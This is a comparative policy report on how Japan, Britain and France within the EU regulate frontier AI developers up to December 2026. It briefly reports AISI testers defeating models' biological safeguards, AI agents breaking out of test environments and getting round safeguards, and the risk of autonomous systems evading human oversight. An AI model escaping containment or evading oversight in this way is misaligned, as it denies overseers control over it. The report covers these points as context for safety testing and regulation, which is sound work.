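The Cabinet adopted Japan's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. In the plan, the government warned that Japan "cannot afford to fall behind" and called for a "strategic offensive" built on trustworthy AI. It wants Japan to develop AI without relying only on other countries, using Japanese-language data and models that suit its culture and customs. The plan emphasises "physical AI", which controls robots, vehicles and factories, because Japan has good industrial data and a broad manufacturing base. It also supports AI chips, data centres and a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer.

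The plan sets no spending total. Timewell, a Japanese company that writes about AI policy, puts the investment at more than 1 trillion yen, but that figure isn't in the plan. Four days before the Cabinet adopted the plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Onoda to add investment targets and a public-private roadmap by the summer, according to an April 2026 Cabinet Office paper on revising the plan.

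The plan promised to immediately double the staff of Japan's AI safety institute. Its benchmark was Britain's institute, which had about 200 people and a budget of roughly £100 million. The plan doesn't give the Japanese institute's staff size at the time, so it is unclear whether doubling it would match Britain's.

The government also relies on guidelines. The headquarters adopted a general set under Article 13 in December 2025, and on 31 March 2026 two ministries published version 1.2 of their AI guidelines for business. According to Timewell, this version is the first to cover AI agents and physical AI explicitly. These guidelines are not legally binding on any company, including frontier developers. Developers can also report on their safety work through the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 framework that Japan led.

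### Does soft law work on foreign developers?

Supporters of the Japanese approach argue that detailed rules written in advance soon go out of date, while officials can revise guidelines quickly. The ministries extended the March guidelines to AI agents, for example, without waiting for the Diet. Supporters also assume that companies follow official advice even when they don't have to, because they care about their reputation and their relations with the government.

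That assumption is reasonable for a Japanese bank or manufacturer that deals with ministries all the time, but less so for a foreign developer whose customers and regulators are mostly elsewhere. X was already facing criticism from several governments over Grok, so criticism from Tokyo would have done little further damage to its reputation.

But nationality explains only part of the problem. Two of the five companies that broke the platform law were Japanese, even though that law is binding. The working group didn't say whether the companies that refused to cooperate under Article 16 were foreign. The evidence does show that voluntary cooperation sometimes fails, and that the government then can't require companies to provide the information.

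Relying on goodwill can also be unfair to companies that cooperate. Members of the working group warned that the burden would fall mainly on domestic companies if Japan couldn't enforce its rules abroad, according to *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026), by the small news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

### The turn towards penalties in 2026

Policy hardened after April 2026. The government had expected to revise its Basic Plan about once a year but released a new draft in June, after six months. In the draft, it drew attention to the growing risk of cyberattacks, with models such as Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Later that month, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council wrote in an opinion on reform in the AI era that modernising the rules should include adding or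 tightening them where the risks justify it.

The final version, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), followed in July. It commits the government to reviewing the AI Promotion Act because of highly capable frontier AI, and to using Article 16 more quickly in the meantime. The government wants the safety institute to evaluate such models before they can threaten national security, and it wants government agencies to use the models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

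Competitiveness remained a concern. The same plan says that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. It cites projections of more than 100 trillion yen in public and private investment in specialised AI, AI robots and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. It also refers to a 2026 amendment that lets companies share personal data without consent if they use it only for AI development or other statistical work. The amendment penalises companies that break its conditions.

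A working group on the AI Promotion Act first met on 28 October. Its members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases and not in others. They noted that the article deals with infringements that have already happened, and asked whether the government could demand a report when harm was only likely.

On 18 November the group's officials circulated an outline of what the law should contain. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes it in *AI Act Outline Limits Penalties to Companies That Defy Reports or Orders* (2026). The main changes would be:

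| | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No specific duty | Duty for providers of highly capable AI |
| Information | General duty to cooperate, with no penalty | Duty to report serious harm and answer government requests |
| Government powers | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying the government |

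The duties would cover only three dangers: cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected AI behavior that causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover everything else. A company that only builds another developer's model into its product would probably have lighter duties, or none.

A provider would not be punished for poor safeguards alone, but it could be punished if it refused to report or ignored the government's demand to fix them. Officials could therefore ask for improvements before punishing anyone. The weakness is that a careless company would face no penalty until the government noticed the problem, so the approach relies heavily on the reporting duty and on the safety institute's ability to test models.

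The outline doesn't say how capable a model must be to fall under the duties. Officials compared the European and American compute thresholds, but at the first meeting someone argued that developers would need less compute over time and that Japan should measure capability too. The duties would cover foreign providers if people in Japan used their service to a certain extent. A model that its developer withheld from Japanese customers might therefore escape the law.

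Six developers gave their views on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers only, with requirements that included incident reports and a risk report every six months. It wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation and report. Google opposed any duties before a model's release and wanted incident reports only where a model had actually caused serious harm in Japan. The Japanese developer SB Intuitions asked for protection of its trade secrets and for rules that worked equally well on foreign companies. Anthropic's support for binding rules is evidence against the fear that any binding duty would drive American developers away, although the design it requested would add little cost for a company already reporting elsewhere.

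On 27 November a government panel presented the outline of a draft bill. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), it would require providers of advanced AI services to take steps against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Jiji gave no figures for the penalties, but *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. That fine would be about 30 times South Korea's maximum but still small for a frontier developer. A prison sentence could worry a company's managers in Japan more than the fine. The government wants to submit the bill to the Diet soon.

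The working group's outline nevertheless says that regulating the development and use of AI as such would be inappropriate, and that Japan need not change its policy of promoting AI to become more competitive. Other parts of the government are still removing rules. According to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*, the regulatory reform council plans to recommend ways of easing restrictions on AI and self-driving vehicles around May 2027. On 5 December, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government would review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to make AI easier to use.

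## United Kingdom: expert testing without a frontier AI law

Britain has no law that places duties on frontier developers. It relies on AISI, whose experts test advanced models before release with the developers' consent. Governments of both main parties have said that binding rules would eventually be necessary, but Parliament had not passed any by early December 2026. By then, ministers were seeking some powers over AI through a cyber security bill. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, nevertheless argued that a legal duty to test frontier models could cause Britain to lose access to them.

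### The 2023 white paper and the first institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its approach in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. For example, the data protection regulator would look at how AI handles personal information, and the medicines regulator would look at AI in medical devices. Ministers chose not to write the principles into law at first because they thought rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation.

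That division of labour works reasonably well for a product with one purpose, but less well for a general-purpose model that may help a nurse, a bank clerk and a hacker, because no regulator is responsible for the model itself. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation once the risks were better understood, but it set no date.

By then it had a body to study those risks. Ministers had set up a taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute. The institute had no regulatory powers.

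Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Britain had declined to sign the Paris declaration. Kyle said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, crime, and help with chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This brought the institute closer to the Trump administration's priorities but did not change its legal position.

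### Labour's promise and the delays

Labour had gone further in its manifesto for the 2024 election, promising "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which listed the government's plans for legislation, included a looser commitment to look for appropriate legislation, but no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that a law would follow in the next year and would turn the developers' voluntary commitments into legal obligations and make the institute more independent of ministers.

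The government never introduced the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported that they would wait at least another year, this time to prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright. On 18 September 2026 it reported that a plan for a law on pre-release testing had lapsed while Keir Starmer was prime minister.

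Fear of losing the AI race therefore only partly explains the delays. The first reported delay had more to do with Washington's reaction than with harm to British developers, since a frontier duty would have affected few of them. The second came from a domestic dispute between AI companies and the creative industries over training data. Tying testing to copyright was probably a mistake, since a narrow testing bill did not need to wait for a copyright settlement.

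Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AI policy since 2023. By 22 July, peers were pressing the new government to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science, as Saran reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026).

Several departments now share responsibility for AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, speaks for the Cabinet Office and for Reynolds's enlarged business department, while the culture department, which has taken on digital policy, is helping to plan for incidents involving AI agents. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table because Britain took the technology seriously, so the change did not demote AI as such. But no single department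 is now clearly responsible for frontier AI legislation, and ministers have since described its prospects differently. Narayan promised in the same speech to "legislate wherever necessary".

### How AISI gets its models

A developer gives AISI's staff early access to a model. They test it and report their findings to the developer, which decides whether to change the model or delay its release. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, which makes it unusually well equipped for a government body in this field.

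Some of AISI's tests measure what a model can do. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools recently broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. Ministers can use such a result to estimate what an attacker with the same tools could attempt, before criminals have shown it in practice.

AISI also tests developers' safeguards by trying to bypass the training and filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one and more than seven hours to defeat those of the other. Better protection had slowed the experts but not stopped them, as they had found a way through the safeguards of every system they had tested by then.

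Access depends on negotiation with the US government as well as with companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan said the government had spent several weeks working with both "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. By then, AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

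The weeks of work to retain AISI's access suggest that it was not secure. IPPR reported the following month that Washington had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, which suggests that the access remained fragile. Britain probably has the most leverage over Google, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It has no comparable leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What AISI cannot compel

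The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs called the institute's work invaluable but pointed out that the institute "is not a regulator". They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the company's view of a model's safety differs from the public assessment.

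AISI doesn't always get access to models before their release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release. Testing after release can still lead to better safeguards, but it can't inform the decision to release.

A disagreement about safety would be more serious. If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous and the developer disagreed, ministers could make their concern public and ask the company to wait. Narayan made a general appeal of this kind in October, telling developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). No British law obliges developers to follow that advice.

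The voluntary system has some advantages. A company may speak more freely to researchers who can't fine it than to an inspector, and AISI can change its tests as quickly as models change. AISI has also shaped government policy without statutory power. Burnham's warning about AI at the end of November drew on its briefings, and he asked AISI to publish its letter to him on the growing risks.

The latest Budget put a further £500 million into a package covering frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much would go to AISI. The extra funding will pay for more testers, but they will still need developers' permission to test.

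### An AI clause in a cyber security bill

Ministers were seeking their new powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. The bill updates the rules that require providers of essential services, such as health care, energy and water, to protect their computer systems. It also extends those rules to data centres and IT service companies and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As first introduced, the bill set the highest fine for most breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

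The Bill finished its committee stage in the Commons in February 2026, was carried over into a new session in May and reached the Lords on 17 June, according to the list of versions in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It was not designed for frontier models. In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding AI products to the definition of a "relevant digital service". They explained in UK Parliament's amendment papers that they wanted to find out whether the definition already included large language models and AI agents.

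On 12 October the government said it was considering how the Bill could deal with AI. It mentioned the risk of autonomous systems evading human oversight, and ways to identify and report near misses. A near miss might be an AI agent getting out of its test environment without doing any damage. A week later, ministers proposed a new clause.

Accounts of the clause differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a power to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. In the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. On her reading, the government could inspect them, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

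The Bill could reach foreign AI developers through their customers, even if the developers have no office in Britain. It lets regulators designate certain companies as critical suppliers because problems at those companies could disrupt the essential services that depend on them. Smith argues that the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could be designated, even if the customer built its own system on an open-weight model.

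The two descriptions are compatible if one concerns the clause's purpose and the other its outer limits. Officials investigating why an AI agent damaged a water company's systems may well need documents from the developer and tests of the model. A power broad enough for that investigation could later support routine inspections. Smith's worry about those limits is therefore reasonable, though it is not evidence that ministers plan to use the power that way.

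Judging by their later behaviour, ministers most likely wanted a broad power in reserve and had a limited first use in mind. When Burnham's office summarised the Bill on 30 November, it mentioned data centres, reporting deadlines and fines, but no power over AI developers. The business committee's report, published a month after ministers proposed the clause, still listed the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps in British law. The government also sent its business secretary on television to reject a testing duty, which it would hardly have done if it meant to impose general testing through the clause.

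Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow the clause, so much of the detail would come later. Secondary legislation consists of regulations that ministers make under an existing Act. Parliament can normally approve or reject them but not amend them. This method lets the government keep up with the technology, but it strengthens Smith's complaint about scrutiny. She noted that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving the Lords and the Commons perhaps one real chance to examine it.

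Even the broad version would leave much of frontier AI uncovered. A developer becomes a critical supplier only if essential services use its model, so the clause would probably exclude a model that is still in training, one that the company uses only internally, and a foreign model that only attackers use. The clause would therefore apply too late to substitute for a frontier duty, because the model would already have to be in use.

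### Powers over customers and data centres

A separate set of government amendments, published on 24 August, would let ministers act without the developer's cooperation. A senior minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products, or disable or remove those already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government adapted powers it had used against Huawei equipment in 5G networks.

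It removed some of the safeguards in the process. Ministers would have to publish a notice of any order they gave, but the notice would name only the company that received the order, and nobody would have to send the supplier a copy. This power could keep a dangerous model out of the electricity grid fairly quickly, but it would not stop the developer from selling the model to everyone else in Britain.

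Some parliamentarians also wanted a power to order emergency shutdowns. While the Bill was in the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers". Under *Alex Sobel's amendment*, they could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, in a security or operational emergency. In September peers were still calling for a "kill switch" of this kind, as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026). Such a switch would work on computers in Britain, but many of the frontier models that British companies use run in data centres abroad, where a British order would have no direct effect.

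The Bill had not become law by 30 November, when Burnham's office said that the government "will pass" it. The office also announced another amendment, which would commit ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. The announcement followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham believed AI tools had probably made possible.

### The campaign for binding rules

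Backbenchers and peers had been pressing for a frontier law well before the clause appeared. PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group that wants to halt frontier development, coordinated a cross-party letter in which more than 60 politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in the way it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group also helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. That month, the Guardian reported that over 100 parliamentarians had backed a call from another campaign group, ControlAI, for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

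These campaigners have an obvious agenda, and some want to slow AI down in general. The business committee is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it wants Britain to adopt AI faster, and seven of its eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise the annual growth of British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade. The committee calculates that growth at the upper end would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

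Like other supporters of regulation, the committee argues that adoption depends on trust. It says this trust has been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, entered government systems and got round safeguards. The reasoning is sensible, but the OECD's figures measure what AI could add to growth, not how much of that growth depends on regulation.

Filling several of the ten gaps the committee identified would require new legal powers. Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, no independent check of developers' safety claims and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It also lacks adequate controls on how companies use a model internally before release, safeguards for irreversible releases, and protection for whistleblowers.

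To deal with them, the committee proposed measures including targeted legislation, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Its most ambitious domestic proposal is a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This would go further than South Korea's duty, which concerns how developers manage and report risks. Its effect would depend heavily on how Parliament defined the harms and the acceptable level of risk. The committee put the lack of such definitions first on its list.

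### Burnham's warning and Reynolds's refusal

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself with little or no human direction. He wanted countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems, and made this a priority for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with a "Manchester Compact" as the goal. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

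According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for agreement on four "guardrails". British law guarantees little of what he was asking other countries to accept:

| What Burnham wants countries to agree | Position in Britain, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | No general power to halt a frontier model |
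| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | No mandatory reporting of AI incidents |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | AISI tests models with the developers' consent |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | No duty on frontier developers to prevent misuse |

For the time being, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

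Six days later, on the BBC, Reynolds rejected calls to make independent testing before release a legal duty. He said that if Britain did so, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He thought that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that he pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China.

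Burnham's and Reynolds's positions are logically compatible, since the danger can be urgent even if only an international agreement can deal with it. But they are hard to reconcile in practice, because Britain is asking other governments to accept checks that it has decided not to require itself. If negotiations take years, British policy will depend on the companies' goodwill throughout the period Burnham considers most dangerous. In the same week, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also said that testing before release should become the norm.

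Reynolds was worried about two kinds of access, and the argument is stronger for one than for the other. The first is access for British customers, who might get new models late or not at all. This would hurt the country, which depends on foreign models for cyber defence and business. Two government pilots had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, according to Narayan. But developers already let AISI test many of their models, so requiring them to do so would add fairly little to their costs. Some releases already reach Britain late, even without a frontier AI law. Anthropic's support for binding rules in Japan also suggests that not every legal duty would drive developers away.

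The second kind is AISI's own access to American tools before their release. Constantin, citing the Guardian, writes that officials fear a new regulator could lead AISI to lose this access. This fear is better founded, because the access is voluntary and companies or the US government can withdraw it at any time. A law could ease the problem by keeping AISI as a research partner and having another body handle orders and fines. But the US government might still object to a foreign government demanding unreleased American models.

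Reynolds goes too far in claiming that no single country could pass such a law. South Korea has passed a duty for frontier AI without waiting for other countries, and Japan is drafting one. Neither country makes independent testing a condition of release, so Reynolds can fairly say that the specific duty he rejected would be new. No model has yet been publicly identified as falling under the Korean duty, so it offers little evidence about whether developers would leave.

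Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries already do this with foreign cars and medicines. A car sold in Britain must meet safety requirements there even if it was built in Japan. Byrne is right on this point, and the large number of foreign developers is no legal obstacle to this.

Terms of sale, however, do not cover models that developers keep for internal use, and they are hard to enforce on models that anyone can download, a problem that Byrne's own committee raised about Chinese open-weight systems. A company can also refuse the terms and give up the British market. Whether it would depends on the cost of compliance, but neither Reynolds nor the officials behind him have published an estimate of what a testing duty would cost or named a developer that has threatened to leave.

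## France: bargaining for its developers inside the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets the rules for frontier developers in France, so the French government's preferences show mainly in what it has sought in EU negotiations. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to keep binding duties on general-purpose models out of the Act, partly for the sake of Mistral. The duties still became law, and the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postponed other parts of the Act, left them almost unchanged.

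### The November 2023 dispute

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and designed it around uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that added duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies use to build many products. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member governments.

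France had already voiced doubts in early June 2023, when its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said he did not want to constrain European companies competing with the American giants. Mistral's three founders signed a joint letter from industry soon afterwards. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) called their signatures surprising, because Mistral might have gained from strict copyright rules. Its American rivals had already trained their systems with little regard for copyright.

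At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large countries asked negotiators to withdraw the planned rules on foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out, according to *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss, said the following week that on the day of the walkout he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at most.

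Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, defended the French position in a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November. He compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and leave the language alone. The next day Macron said at a start-up event that the EU should regulate uses rather than technologies, and that its rules should be "controlled, not punitive", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023).

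On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted European companies to emerge that could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, also cited global competition in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), saying Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology "if we want to play in the top AI ...".

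The governments called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would publish a model card, a document explaining how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The card might include the number of parameters and the results of bias and security tests. A European body could check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code of conduct.

Developers would face no penalties at first. If they repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct themselves, the EU could add penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment. The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", which would have placed stricter duties on the most powerful models.

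### How much Mistral mattered

France and Germany argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Their argument is better evidence of Mistral's importance than its political connections, which were also strong. Cédric O, a close ally of Macron and his digital minister until 2022, was leading the company's lobbying (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, publicly objected to a former minister lobbying on a subject he had handled in government.

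O's role doesn't prove that he changed Macron's mind. Macron had his own reasons to want a French AI industry, and Germany, which had its own AI start-up, Aleph Alpha, reached the same position.

The plan had a serious flaw for many of the European companies it was meant to help. As Meyer explained, it would have covered the ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model behind it. A small French company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-4 would have been legally responsible for compliance, while OpenAI held much of the information needed to comply. Model cards would have supplied some of that information, but a developer that published a poor card would have faced no penalty for some time.

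Mensch's comparison with C is also weaker than it sounds. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of security flaws, which a programming language can't do by itself. The comparison fit the small models Mistral was releasing in 2023 much better than today's frontier models.

Voss replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which Parliament was already asking for. The Commission meanwhile offered a compromise under which makers of particularly powerful models would document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer thought the compromise was so much weaker than Parliament's version that the talks would probably run into 2024.

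### What the final Act kept and softened

In fact the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after mediation by Spain, which held the Council presidency. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online, and entered into force that August. On the main points France had lost:

| | French, German and Italian paper | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
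| All general-purpose models | Model cards under a code of conduct | Binding duties on documentation, copyright and training data |
| The most powerful models | No stricter tier | Further duties on safety and security |
| Role of codes | The main instrument | One way to show compliance with the law |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines, starting a year after the duties |

France got some of what it wanted. The heaviest duties cover only models with systemic risk, and in December 2023 the compute threshold for these was well above anything Mistral had released. Mistral had also planned to release its models openly. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation or give information to companies that build on those models, unless the model poses systemic risk.

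The year between the start of the duties and the start of fines also resembles the observation period in the joint paper, but lawmakers set a fixed end date and did not make penalties depend on repeated breaches. It is hard to say how much of all this France won by itself, because Germany and Italy wanted much the same and European industry was also lobbying hard.

Macron was dissatisfied with the deal. Two days later, he said in Toulouse that Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and risked regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). This is a rather odd objection to the frontier duties, since they fall mostly on foreign companies, but it has more force against the rules on high-risk uses.

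### Duties for general-purpose models

The basic duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* lists them. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation on the model;
- give certain information to companies that build on it;
- have a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the data used for training.

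Models with systemic risk also carry the frontier duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training compute crosses the 10²⁵ threshold. The total includes compute used for generating synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as the main training run, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception.

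The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

The Commission may amend the threshold to keep up with the technology, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Raising it above 2.1 × 10²⁵ would free both Mistral models on Epoch AI's list from the presumption, so France has an interest in a change that regulators may need to make anyway.

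artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of the frontier duties. Developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, whether these come from developing the model, selling it or using it. If a serious incident occurs, they must report it without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, along with possible ways to correct it. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

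These duties go further than Korea's, but they have limits. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Developers can also do their own testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluation, but finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and harms than any US state law.

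### The code of practice

The Act contains little detail on how a developer should evaluate a model or judge its risks. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is for developers of systemic-risk models, who should write a safety framework that sets out in advance which risks they will accept and what they will do about the others.

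Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories in August 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them.

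Mistral signed the code in the same month that Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The company evidently thought it could comply, though it would have preferred to wait. The code also gives France part of what it asked for in 2023, because developers helped shape the detailed rules. However, a developer that ignores them now risks a fine.

### The Commission's powers and the size of the fines

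The Commission's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, escalate in stages. If the information a developer provides is not enough, the Commission can get access to the model and evaluate it. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can call for measures to reduce that risk. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power will worry people who already blame EU rules for late releases. Before making such a request, the Commission may open a dialogue with the developer, and it can make suitable commitments from the developer binding.

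Although the article uses the word "requests", the European Commission can fine a developer under *Article 101* for ignoring one. It can also fine developers for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. These fines apply only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, and the two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

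3% × €500 million = €15 million

A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €3 billion, while one with a turnover of €100 million could face up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. For most other breaches of the Act, fines for small companies are capped at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. Article 101 has no such rule for model developers, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The maximum fine can therefore be a larger share of turnover for a young European developer than for Google, an outcome France did not seek.

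Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. Both of Mistral's models on Epoch AI's list fall into that group. French start-ups can also use the Commission's powers indirectly, because a company that builds on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if the developer breaks its duties.

### Investment at the Paris summit

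By the time the basic duties applied, Macron had shifted his focus from the text of the Act to investment. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he announced €109 billion in private investment in French AI, much of it from foreign investors, including the UAE. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, then announced a €200 billion fund for Europe.

The president's argument was about dependence on foreign technology. According to Chatham House, he later said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", meaning that Europe could not be content to use American or Chinese technology on other people's terms. Foreign money for data centres only partly addresses that worry. It puts computing capacity in France, under French law, but foreign investors still own part of it and most of the chips come from an American company.

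French politicians wanted to compete in AI but still accepted some regulation. In a question in the Assemblée nationale, one deputy called it legitimate for Europe to decide what to forbid and what to supervise, but also wanted Europe to have its own champions rather than leave the contest to the United States and China. The deputy also asked for European training data, so that generative AI would name Clément Ader, a Frenchman, as the inventor of the aeroplane.

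Safety had little place at the Paris AI summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that organisations presented work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. A session on the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit had initiated, took place in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes as a disappointed member of the AI safety community, but the summit's new name and headline announcements support his account.

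France had still hoped for a joint declaration. The Times reported that the United States had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked burdensome regulation. The United States did not sign, which observers attributed partly to the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion.

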